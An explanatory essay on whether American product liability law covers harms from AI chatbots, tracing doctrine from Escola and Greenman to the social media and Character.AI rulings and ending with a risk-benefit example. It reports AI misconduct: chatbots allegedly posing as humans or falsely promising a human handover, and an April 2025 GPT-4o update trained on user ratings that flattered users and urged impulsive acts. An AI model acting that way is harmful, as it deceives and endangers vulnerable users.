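# Can product liability law cover informational and psychological harms from AI?

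## How a product liability claim works

Product liability law requires makers and sellers of defective products to compensate the people those products injure. American courts developed most of it in the twentieth century, in cases about bottled drinks, cars, power tools and medicines. In recent years claimants have used it against social media apps and chatbots (programs that converse with users in ordinary language). Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, surveys disputes over a suicide, a mass shooting at a university and a double murder, along with complaints of addiction, mental impairment and false statements. In most of these disputes the alleged harm came through words on a screen, and lawyers are arguing over whether rules for physical goods apply to such harm.

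Strict liability, which is liability without proof that the defendant was careless, sets product liability apart from most injury law. The usual alternative is negligence, or liability for failing to take reasonable care. Product liability is mainly state law in the United States, so the balance between the two varies by state.

### From an exploding bottle to a general rule

For a long time, an injured consumer had two poor options, as Pushaw explains in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (2025). Contract law helped only people who had bought directly from the seller, and the seller could disclaim its promises. A negligence claim required proof of the manufacturer's fault, which a consumer with little money could rarely get.

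That difficulty arose in the Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand, cutting blood vessels, nerves and muscle. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages, according to a later chapter of the same title. A colleague had thrown away the broken glass, and Escola could not identify a specific careless act by the bottling company.

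The majority of the court upheld her $2,900 jury award under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule of evidence that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. The company alone had filled and inspected the bottle, and an engineer had testified that the industry's standard pressure tests were close to infallible. The jury could therefore find negligence even though the company had presented evidence of its precautions.

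Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the route "needlessly circuitous". He reasoned that if jurors may disregard a company's evidence of care, the company is already liable without fault, and courts might as well adopt that rule openly. Lawyers still cite the reasons he gave for it. An injury can ruin the injured person, while the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. The manufacturer can also anticipate some dangers and guard against their return, which the public cannot do. And it knows its own manufacturing process, whereas the injured person can seldom identify the cause of the defect or rebut the company's account of its care.

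Nearly two decades later, Traynor wrote the California Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a combination power tool his wife had given him when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to notify it of a broken warranty, a promise about the goods. The court held that this rule of sales law did not apply to claims by injured consumers who had never dealt with the manufacturer. It also held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts a product on the market knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the product injures someone. This liability arises under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and does not require a contract.

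The rule spread beyond California through a Restatement. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements to set out judge-made law in an orderly form. They reflect the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court" (American Law Institute, 2025). Courts do not have to follow them, but many find them highly persuasive, according to Brooklyn Law School. The Institute approved Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1964 and published it in 1965. The section made commercial sellers liable for physical harm from any product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Sellers were liable even if they had been careful, and the injured person did not need to have bought anything from them.

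Section 402A went well beyond existing law. Its drafter, William Prosser, cited forty cases in support, but Pushaw reports that George Priest, a historian of the subject, later found that only three clearly endorsed strict product liability and five more possibly did. Courts still accepted the rule. Fourteen states adopted it within three years, and about three times as many had done so after roughly a decade.

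The legal text *Products Liability* lists Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia as states that do not recognise strict product liability claims. In North Carolina, a 1995 provision in the General Assembly's *Chapter 99B. Products Liability* rules out strict liability in tort in product cases, but claimants there can still sue for negligence or breach of warranty.

### The same bottle under two rules

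Suppose a bottling company fills its bottles to the correct pressure, buys its glass from a reputable maker and tests every bottle with the best equipment available. One bottle has a hairline flaw that no test could reveal, and it bursts in a customer's hand.

If the customer sues for negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts generally judge this by balancing the cost of extra precautions against their benefits (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014). She cannot name a precaution the company should have taken but didn't, so she loses and pays her own medical bills. Under strict liability, she has to show that the bottle was defective when it left the company and that the defect caused the cut. She wins, and the company treats her compensation as a cost of selling drinks.

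A strict product liability claim requires a defect, so it does not cover every accident. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that products that work exactly as they should also injure people. A cook who slips with a non-defective kitchen knife, for example, has no claim against the knife's maker.

In an opinion reprinted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User* (2016), a court extended section 402A to injured bystanders, relying heavily on sellers' ability to buy insurance and share the cost. The dissenting judge, Stephenson, objected that the ability to insure is not a valid reason to make an innocent seller pay. The argument about evidence does not have this weakness, and it applies easily to software because a developer has the design documents and test results, while a user has little more than a record of the conversation.

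### Three kinds of defect

In 1998 the Institute replaced section 402A. The volume on product liability in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts defects into three categories. The definitions, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* prints in full, come to this:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and it counts even if the maker took all possible care. One bottle in a batch has a crack in it.
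- A design defect is a danger in the whole product line. The design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every bottle of a certain model has glass too thin for the pressure inside, and thicker glass would hold.
- A failure to warn is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, where that lack makes the product not reasonably safe. The bottles burst in a hot car, and the label has nothing on it about heat.

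Some courts use other tests for a design defect, such as whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the requirement to show an alternative design remains controversial.

Almost all claims against AI companies allege design or warning defects. A chatbot's operator usually serves the same system to many people, so there is rarely a faulty copy to compare with the others. In the suits over character chatbots that the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes, the plaintiffs primarily allege that the developers designed a product that was unsafe for young users and did not adequately warn of the risks.

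This is awkward for claimants if Priest's history is right. Priest argued that the drafters of section 402A meant only to simplify recovery for manufacturing defects, and that courts later stretched the section to cover design and warnings. Pushaw defends that reading against several critics. Their argument about the drafters is serious, but it has less force against the rule itself. The *Greenman* court had already referred to a defect "in design and manufacture" a year before the Institute approved section 402A, and courts have heard design and warning claims for decades.

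### The harms at issue and the five points of a claim

Three sorts of harm from AI come up repeatedly, and an invented case of each will show where the law strains.

False information can cause physical harm, as when a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, gets a confident but mistaken yes, and ends up in hospital.

In one example of manipulation and psychological injury, a lonely fifteen-year-old spends his nights on a companion app that sends pleading messages whenever he tries to log off. He stops sleeping, then stops going to school, and a doctor diagnoses him with depression.

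A hospital might discriminate, for example, by ranking job applicants with software that marks down older people, so that a well-qualified 58-year-old nurse never gets an interview.

To win in product liability, each of them would have to get past five points.

1. There must be a product. A bottle plainly is one. Many courts have limited product liability to tangible things and treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas, though the Congressional Research Service reports that some now treat particular software functions as products.
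2. The product must be defective. A sound bottle does not explode, but a chatbot that gives some wrong answers may be working about as well as anyone knows how to make it work. The man with the medicines needs to identify something wrong with the design or the warnings, beyond the fact that the answer was false.
3. The injury must be one that the law compensates. Section 402A covered physical harm to people and property, and the 1998 text refers to "harm to persons or property". The man in hospital qualifies. The nurse has lost wages and nothing else, which lawyers call pure economic loss, and product liability does not ordinarily cover it. The boy's depression lies between the two.
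4. The defect must have caused the injury. Nobody doubted what cut Gladys Escola's hand. The boy's lawyers would have to separate the effect of the app's design from that of his loneliness, his family and his school, any of which the company will offer as the real cause.
5. No defence may override the claim. Some defences concern the user's own conduct, such as ignoring clear warnings or altering the product. In a few states, Alabama and Maryland among them, any fault on the claimant's part defeats the claim, while California reduces the award in proportion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues* (2005). Companies whose products deal in words can also invoke freedom of speech and Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of information others provide.

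The claimant has to prove the first four points. The defendant normally has to establish a defence.

### What the label changes

All three could sue without relying on product liability. The man and the boy might allege ordinary negligence, and the nurse could sue under discrimination law. Lawyers still use product liability, partly because a claimant who can show that an app was defective does not have to prove that any engineer or manager was careless.

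In practice this advantage is smaller than it sounds. According to a 2014 Congressional Research Service overview, many courts apply true strict liability only to manufacturing defects and judge design and warning claims by what amounts to a negligence standard, though they still call it "strict". This is because the definitions above make it hard to decide whether an alternative design was "reasonable" without deciding whether a reasonable company would have adopted it. AI claims are mostly about design and warnings, so the claimant will often have to prove something close to carelessness.

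A second advantage of product liability is that a company may be less able to avoid it by contract. In *Greenman*, the Supreme Court of California based strict liability partly on courts' refusal to let a manufacturer define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products. A company that relies on a disclaimer in its terms of use is similarly trying to define its own responsibility.

The label also brings in more defendants. Under the traditional rule, every commercial seller in the chain of distribution is liable, from the manufacturer through the wholesaler to the shop, even if it did nothing wrong. Someone who sells a used car to a neighbour is not covered, because they are not in the business of selling cars. A manufacturer is liable even if the defect began elsewhere, because strict liability "encompasses defects regardless of their source", as the Supreme Court of California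 held in a 1964 case against Ford. This matters for AI because one company often builds its product on another's model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to go forward against both the chatbot's developer and Google, which allegedly made a component, the underlying language model.

A shop or distributor that has to pay can usually recover the money from its supplier, so the manufacturer should ultimately bear the cost if it is still solvent. Some legislatures still thought this was too hard on innocent sellers. By 2005, according to a Congressional Research Service survey, Georgia and Nebraska had limited sellers' liability to their own negligence or breach of warranty, while California, Florida and New York had kept the traditional rule.

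## Whether an app and the words it produces are a product

Section 402A never defined "product", but its drafters gave examples, such as a car, a tyre, a water heater and an insecticide, all physical things. Section 19 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property" that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as buildings and electricity, count if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible personal property. Services, human blood and human tissue do not count.

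Electricity is the usual example of an intangible product, and most courts treat it as one after it has passed through the customer's meter. In a 1985 California case, *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric*, a 7,000-volt surge entered a woman's home and gave her a severe shock, and the appeals court let her argue that the electricity itself was defective. The court's reasons were practical. Strict liability would spare her from proving negligence, make the public safer, and let the utility spread the cost among its customers. Traynor had given much the same reasons in *Escola*, and they would apply to a software company too.

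In *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that the drafters of section 19 took no position on whether software is a product. They noted that scholars had long urged courts to treat it as one. They also pointed to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales, under which mass-marketed software can count as "goods" but software written for one customer is a service.

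### Books and aeronautical charts

Courts had meanwhile decided a series of cases about wrong information, and these matter most for AI that harms people through words. One was *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two mushroom enthusiasts had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States but had neither written nor edited the book.

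The court said the book's paper and print might be a product but its ideas and expression were not, because "[p]roducts liability law is geared to the tangible world". The judges worried that authors would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, and they accepted the risk that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. Putnam did not have to print a warning either, since it would have had to check the book to know what to warn about.

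The claimants had proposed limiting strict liability to books of instructions for dangerous activities. The court thought this limit "illusory" because it saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live a good life.

Their better argument was that several courts had already held aeronautical charts to be products. The Ninth Circuit had done so in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), under Nevada law, and in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), under California law. A California appeals court reached the same result in *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), where the chart left out the highest land near an airport and showed a lower hill instead. The trial court had not let the jury consider strict liability because it believed the doctrine covered only inherently dangerous things, such as explosives. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a sheet of paper might be harmless,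 but it would be "difficult indeed to conceive of a salable commodity with more inherent ..." than a chart with that omission.

The *Winter* court accepted these decisions but distinguished them. It reasoned that charts are "highly technical tools" and most like a compass. A compass can injure someone by pointing the wrong way and leading her over a cliff. The court compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass, and called such a book "pure thought and expression".

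How people use the chart and the guide explains this line better than tangibility does, since both were harmless printed paper carrying wrong information. A pilot in cloud reads a height off the chart and flies by it, with no room for interpretation, and anyone can prove the error by measuring the mountain. Gonzalez Rogers similarly writes that courts thought errors in charts "unambiguous" and so "more akin to a classic product defect".

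That reason is sensible, but it doesn't fit the mushroom guide well. Whether a species is deadly is as much a matter of fact as the height of a hill, and a forager in the woods relies on the guide much as a pilot relies on a chart. The 1998 Restatement avoids this problem by questioning the chart cases, on the view that a false chart is better treated as misrepresentation, a separate civil wrong. The chart cases are therefore a narrow exception, with weaker authority behind them than their number suggests.

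### Which side a chatbot's answer falls on

The man who asked about his two medicines might have used either of two kinds of software. One is a drug checker, where he enters two names and sees a green or red light. This is close to an aeronautical chart because it does one job, it gives everyone the same result, and a pharmacist can show when the result is wrong. It also fits an aside in *Winter*, which suggested that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might resemble a compass.

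The other is a general chatbot, which gives him the same wrong answer in a friendly paragraph. It looks more like the encyclopedia. It covers every subject, its wording varies, and it is hard to name one result its developer designed it to produce. A court that followed *Winter* closely would probably treat the paragraph like the book. The man could fairly reply that Putnam only passed on someone else's text, whereas the chatbot's developer built the system that composed the answer. That weakens the comparison with an innocent publisher, but the answer is still not a tangible thing.

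He could also argue that the program, rather than the sentence it produced, was defective. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a woman went blind after taking a drug. The pharmacy's software had shortened the patient leaflet and dropped the manufacturer's most serious warning. The software company argued that information is not a product. The California appeals court replied that she was alleging a defect in the "software program, not the information it produces," and declined to reject that theory at an early stage. The man could similarly argue that the developer should have connected the chatbot to a database of drug interactions.

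A New York court ruled against a student who was hurt doing a science project from a textbook, partly because people use books by reading them and reading had not hurt the student. That reason does not apply to the fifteen-year-old on the companion app, whose complaint is that the conversations themselves harmed him. But other precedents are against him. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents sued the makers of video games, films and websites after a 14-year-old shot his classmates, and a federal appeals court held that the communicative content of such works is not tangible enough to be a product.

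In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring model was not a product. New Jersey courts used the model to decide whom to release before trial, and a mother sued after a man released under it killed her son. The court reasoned that nobody had distributed the model commercially and that "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products under the 1998 Restatement. A vendor of hiring software does distribute it commercially, but the software's output is still a recommendation, so the second reason would be an obstacle to a claim against the vendor. The decision does not bind later courts.

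### Two rulings on social media

After these cases, lawyers for young social media users had a strong reason to base their claims on the apps' design and say as little as possible about the posts. Two California judges ruled on that approach within about a month of each other. Both had to assume that the alleged facts were true.

In October 2023, in the *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court held that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube are not products. The plaintiffs claimed that the companies had built these platforms to addict minors, who then suffered depression, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Kuhl reasoned that the platforms are not tangible, because "one cannot reach out and touch them", and that they do not resemble tangible goods in the ways that matter.

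Kuhl started from the problems that had led courts to adopt strict liability, which were the consumer's distance from the manufacturer and the difficulty of proving its fault. A social media user, by contrast, deals directly with the company. The algorithm also adapts to each person, so users do not all receive the same thing. And the claimants said the companies had chosen the addictive features on purpose, so the alleged harm did not come from a hidden flaw.

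Kuhl also thought that the usual tests for a defect would not work, because a social media site, unlike a lawn mower, has no single purpose against which to judge its design. A grandmother may want it for pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants it for finding customers. She compared the use of product liability here to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She also rejected the practical reasons that had persuaded the court in the electricity case. If easier proof and cost-spreading were enough, she wrote, "virtually all torts would be treated as product liability claims".

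She dismissed all four product claims, including the two based on negligent design and negligent failure to warn. The ordinary negligence claim went ahead, along with a claim that Meta had concealed what it knew.

Some of this reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot, which writes a new reply for each user and may have no single purpose. Kuhl's point about deliberate features applies less well. When a chatbot wrongly approves two medicines, its developer did not intend the mistake. The man cannot tell which step in the development went wrong, which puts him in much the same position as Gladys Escola.

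Gonzalez Rogers faced similar claims in the federal coordinated proceeding, and in November 2023 she refused to give one answer for a whole platform. Both sides had taken all-or-nothing positions, which she called "overly simplistic and misguided". She was largely unpersuaded by the claimants' general arguments. She reasoned that hiring "product managers" does not make a website a product, and that an app is intangible even if the phone running it vibrates in the user's hand. She also did not see the point of comparing an app with a container from the Container Store.

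Instead, she wrote, "it is the functionalities of the alleged products that must be analyzed". For each feature she asked whether it resembled tangible property or was closer to ideas and expression. These are some of the features she let through, with her reasons:

| Feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks, parental controls and notices to parents | Medicine bottles and televisions have parental locks, and the complaint concerns access, whatever the content |
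| No tools to limit time in the app | Timers and alarms do the same job |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Users do this themselves, without an employee's help, so it is not like a service |
| No label on edited photos | A label helps the viewer interpret the photo without changing it, though this was "a closer question" |
| Filters that alter a person's appearance | A filter is a tool, separate from the picture the user makes with it |
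| Snapchat's Speed Filter, which adds the user's current speed to a photo | The Ninth Circuit had let a similar negligent-design claim proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) |

The table leaves out the most important features, recommendation algorithms and endless feeds. Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed the claims about them under Section 230, so she never decided whether they are products. Claims under Ohio law also failed, because Ohio's statute covers only tangible things.

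Her method suits the way people complain about apps, and it avoids putting one label on software that does many things. But its comparisons are loose. Section 19 concerns how an item reaches people and how they use it, while a childproof cap and a parental control mainly share a purpose. An imaginative lawyer could find a physical counterpart for most software features. For a chatbot, the method works well on the features around the conversation, such as age checks and time limits. It helps much less with the part that writes the replies, since no familiar household object does that.

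### The ruling on Character.AI

A federal judge in the Middle District of Florida faced this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the Character.AI app. Florida follows section 402A and so has no definition of "product". Its supreme court decides new cases by considering the purpose of strict liability and the decisions of other states.

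Judge Anne Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because the company's app distracted him. The Florida court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from any idea it expressed. The precedent is weaker than it looks because it came from a trial court, although Gonzalez Rogers, who also relied on it, took it for an appellate decision. Conway also cited a recommendation from a case against the dating app Grindr, but the court in that case had never adopted it.

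Garcia's complaint covered both content and design. She objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

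Conway's ruling gives claimants more than Kuhl's did, but its line between design and content is hard to apply. Almost any harmful conversation is possible only because somebody designed the software that way, so her reasoning could cover the content that her holding excludes. For example, according to the complaint, characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. Programming them to do so is a design choice, but it reaches the user as words.

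In *Winter*, the judges could separate the book's text from the physical book. A chatbot's text is harder to separate from the product, because the developer's choices in training and configuration shape what it writes. A claimant can therefore describe nearly any bad reply as a design defect, and the company can describe nearly any design complaint as a complaint about words. The missing age check is clearly a design issue, but a character that returns a boy's declarations of love is much harder to classify.

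Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, so Garcia did not yet have to prove anything. For example, Garcia alleged that Google knew of the danger because it had declined to release an earlier model in 2021. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not consider evidence of what Google had since done to correct the problems. Lawyers at the firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, nonetheless expected claimants to keep making similar arguments.

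### The argument that software is a service

Character Technologies argued that its app is a service, and OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. If a court accepts that description, section 19 rules out strict liability. If the app is instead a "product", it comes under a well-developed body of law that some would call "highly punitive", according to the slides of George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

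For decades, courts generally handled disputes over games and programs under contract law, through the agreements users accept before they start, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). Courts have classed Facebook, an online strategy game and a jail's health-record system as services rather than products. A chatbot also resembles a service in that it runs on the company's computers, the user never takes possession of a copy, and the company can change it at any time.

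Kuhl explained the reason for the rule. A service provider usually deals directly with the customer and tailors the work to the customer's needs, so it makes sense to ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the decisions that called web platforms services and found that the courts had offered "minimal, if any, rationale" for doing so.

A stronger reply is that a service normally involves a person doing the work. In the standard examples, such as medical care, legal help and repairs, a court can ask what a competent person would have done. No employee takes part in a conversation with a chatbot. When something goes wrong, the relevant decisions are ones the developer made earlier, for a system that serves a great many people, which is much closer to designing a power tool than to treating a patient. This is still true when the chatbot adapts each reply to the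 user, because the software does the adapting.

An app can also be both a product and a service. In *Brookes*, Lyft provided rides and also designed and distributed the app, and the court judged the app separately. A California trial court had earlier ruled that Uber's app was not a product, partly because passengers used it to get a ride, which is a service. The approach in *Brookes* is less useful against a chatbot company, whose service is the conversation.

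Some critics use AI companies' legal defences against them. OpenAI answered a lawsuit over medical advice by pointing out that its terms tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source. When the family of the teenager Adam Raine sued over his suicide, OpenAI's defence included "improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by PC Gamer. The online essayist scenarica argues in *the warning label* that warnings and misuse are product liability concepts, so OpenAI is using a body of law that it says does not apply. The argument is rhetorically effective but legally weak, because defendants often plead alternative defences, and warnings and the user's conduct matter in negligence cases too.

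Kuhl, Gonzalez Rogers and Conway are trial judges, so their rulings do not bind other courts. In December 2023 the social media companies asked for permission to make an early appeal to the Ninth Circuit on "the applicability of products liability torts to the digital world", according to Law360's *Social Media Firms Seek Interlocutory Appeal In Adolescent Addiction MDL* (2023). Garcia's case settled before any appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. By March 2026 it was still unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Claimants in these cases plead negligence alongside strict liability, so a ruling like Kuhl's would make their case harder to prove but would not end it.

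## Defining a defect in a system that converses

A claimant who persuades a court that an app is a product must still show that it is defective. It is hard to say how a chatbot should answer a lonely teenager, and a 2026 Mondaq article reported that courts had not yet adopted a general theory of defect for chatbots. Courts will probably start from two tests that earlier judges developed for machinery.

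### Two tests from a building site

California's version began with an accident in 1970, when Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, at a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. He was filling in for the regular operator and had driven the loader only a few times. The ground sloped, and as he lifted lumber towards a second storey, the load seemed to tip. His co-workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber hit him.

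Barker's experts thought the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that rest on the ground to steady the machine. The company's experts replied that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape. The trial judge told jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they sided with the company ten to two.

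The state's supreme court reversed the verdict because that instruction required Barker to prove too much. Justice Tobriner's opinion in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) set out two tests for a design defect, and a claimant can win under either.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The claimant shows that he was using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, how the injury happened, and which of its features matter for safety. Jurors rely on their own sense of what people expect. The claimant can win on circumstantial evidence, even if the accident makes it impossible to tell which part was defective.

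Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call "risk-benefit", a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the benefits of leaving it unchanged. The claimant must first show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

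Tobriner put this burden on the company because it has the technical knowledge. An association of trial lawyers objected that any such weighing sounded like negligence. He replied that jurors judge the product in hindsight, not the company's conduct. A company can therefore lose even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Many other states require more of the claimant. Under the 1998 Restatement, the claimant usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend this requirement, which they helped to draft, as the majority rule in American courts. They also argue that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own. In a state with this rule, Barker would have had to prove that outriggers were practical. A claimant against a chatbot company would have to prove that an alternative software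 design was practical, even though the company keeps its test results to itself.

### What people expect of a system that makes mistakes

The consumer-expectations test appeals to claimants because a company may not answer it with expert evidence about costs and benefits. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a car collision case, the Supreme Court of California therefore limited the test to cases where the everyday experience of a product's users is enough to show that the design fell below minimum assumptions about safety. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, the judge must initially decide whether the test applies.

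The court in *Soule* reviewed earlier cases on the consumer expectations test. In one, a bus passenger fell from her seat on a sharp turn and had no grab bar within reach. She needed no expert testimony because jurors know what buses are like. In another, judges doubted that an ordinary consumer would know what to expect of a commercial cotton picker. But a complicated machine can still fail the test. A spring-loaded plate at a loading dock flew apart hours after a forklift struck it, and an appeals court thought a juror with no experience of such plates could conclude that nobody expects that. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), the judges left for trial the question of whether consumers can form expectations about an air bag.

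Chatbots are familiar products, used by hundreds of millions of people, but few users have any idea how one should behave over weeks of emotional conversation. Whether users' expectations can define a defect probably depends on the behaviour in dispute.

A claimant can most easily show a defect when a chatbot poses as a person. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT falsely told a suicidal man it was handing him over to a human. Jurors would not need an expert to tell them that people expect such a message to be true. The defect is nearly as clear when a character insists to a fifteen-year-old that it is real, although an adult who has chosen a role-playing app expects some pretence.

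People's expectations are less clear when a chatbot keeps a distressed user talking. Most would agree that the chatbot should not encourage suicide, but they might disagree about whether it should end the conversation, give a crisis line number or keep listening. If there is no common expectation, a court has to use the risk-utility test.

A defect involving flattery and memory is even harder for the claimant to prove. People expect a chatbot to be polite, and many like one that remembers them. But how flattery and memory interact over several months is as far outside ordinary experience as the safety design of a cotton picker.

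The company will also argue, against the man who asked about his two medicines, that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so a mistake cannot fall short of what users expect. That would have been a good argument under section 402A, whose drafters wanted to cover only dangers greater than an ordinary consumer would contemplate. It is weaker in California, where Tobriner refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce its maker's responsibility. He cited a case in which a power mower could be defective even though its unguarded hole was obvious. If the man loses on consumer expectations, he can still argue that the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

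A plaintiff can dispute the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A person who expects a chatbot to get a date wrong may not expect it to say, without expressing doubt, that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. But the plaintiff's own trust in the answer doesn't settle the matter, because jurors consider what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect.

Consumers' expectations also change over time. In a 1985 case, a woman had become seriously ill from using tampons in 1980, before the public generally knew about toxic shock syndrome. The court held that she had every right to expect that such a seemingly harmless product would not make her gravely ill. People who used companion apps before their dangers were widely known could make the same argument. Later users will find it harder, so a company's legal position perversely improves as its product's reputation gets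 worse.

### A safeguard with invented numbers

Most disputes about chatbots will therefore depend on weighing risks against benefits. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, links this weighing to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A defendant is at fault if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. For an AI system, B includes the cost of content filters, human oversight and similar protections.

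Suppose a company could add a safeguard that detects signs of a suicidal crisis, ends the conversation and shows a crisis line number. The figures below are invented.

- The chatbot has 100 million conversations a year. In 10,000 of them the user is in crisis, and 20 of those users suffer a serious injury.
- The safeguard detects 80 per cent of the crises, including 16 of the 20 that lead to injury. It prevents a quarter of those 16 injuries, which is four.
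- At $5 million per injury, the safeguard prevents $20 million of harm.
- It also interrupts 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, or about a million. At $5 each for annoyance and lost time, these false alarms cost $5 million.
- Running the safeguard costs $3 million, so the total cost is $8 million.

On these figures, leaving the safeguard out makes the design defective. The result is fragile, however, as a few changes show.

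| Change to the figures | Harm prevented | Cost | Is the design defective without the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $8 million | Yes |
| False alarms in 5 per cent of conversations | $20 million | $28 million | No |
| Safeguard prevents 5 per cent of the injuries it could reach | $4 million | $8 million | No |
| Ending conversations abruptly causes three new injuries | $5 million | $8 million | No |
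| False alarms in 5 per cent of conversations, but a gentler message costs users only $1 each time | $20 million | $8 million | Yes |

Even in the original case, there are about 125 false alarms for every real crisis detected, because crises are so rare. The burden of each false alarm therefore matters a great deal. The last row shows why a claimant should choose the alternative design carefully. A message that offers help and lets the conversation continue could be worthwhile where cutting the user off is not, provided it works as well.

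Nobody is likely to know how many injuries the safeguard would prevent. With the other figures unchanged, it pays for itself if it prevents at least 10 per cent of the injuries it could address. If the evidence cannot show whether the true figure is 5 or 25 per cent, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In California, the company would lose because it could not justify its design, while in a state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, the claimant would lose.

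Juries do not normally work through a table like this, and Tobriner gave them factors to consider without a formula. Some juries will also refuse to weigh a child's life against the irritation of a million users. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which facts the lawyers have to contest.

### The flattering update of April 2025

One episode provides unusually good evidence about whether a safer design was feasible. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

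OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

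OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

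Anyone the update harmed could come close to proving a reasonable alternative design, because the safer version had been running days earlier and the company could restore it in a day. A claimant alleging negligence could also point to the testers' doubts. The company's best evidence in response would be that users liked the update, but that is a poor defence when the alleged defect is that the model tells people what they want to hear.

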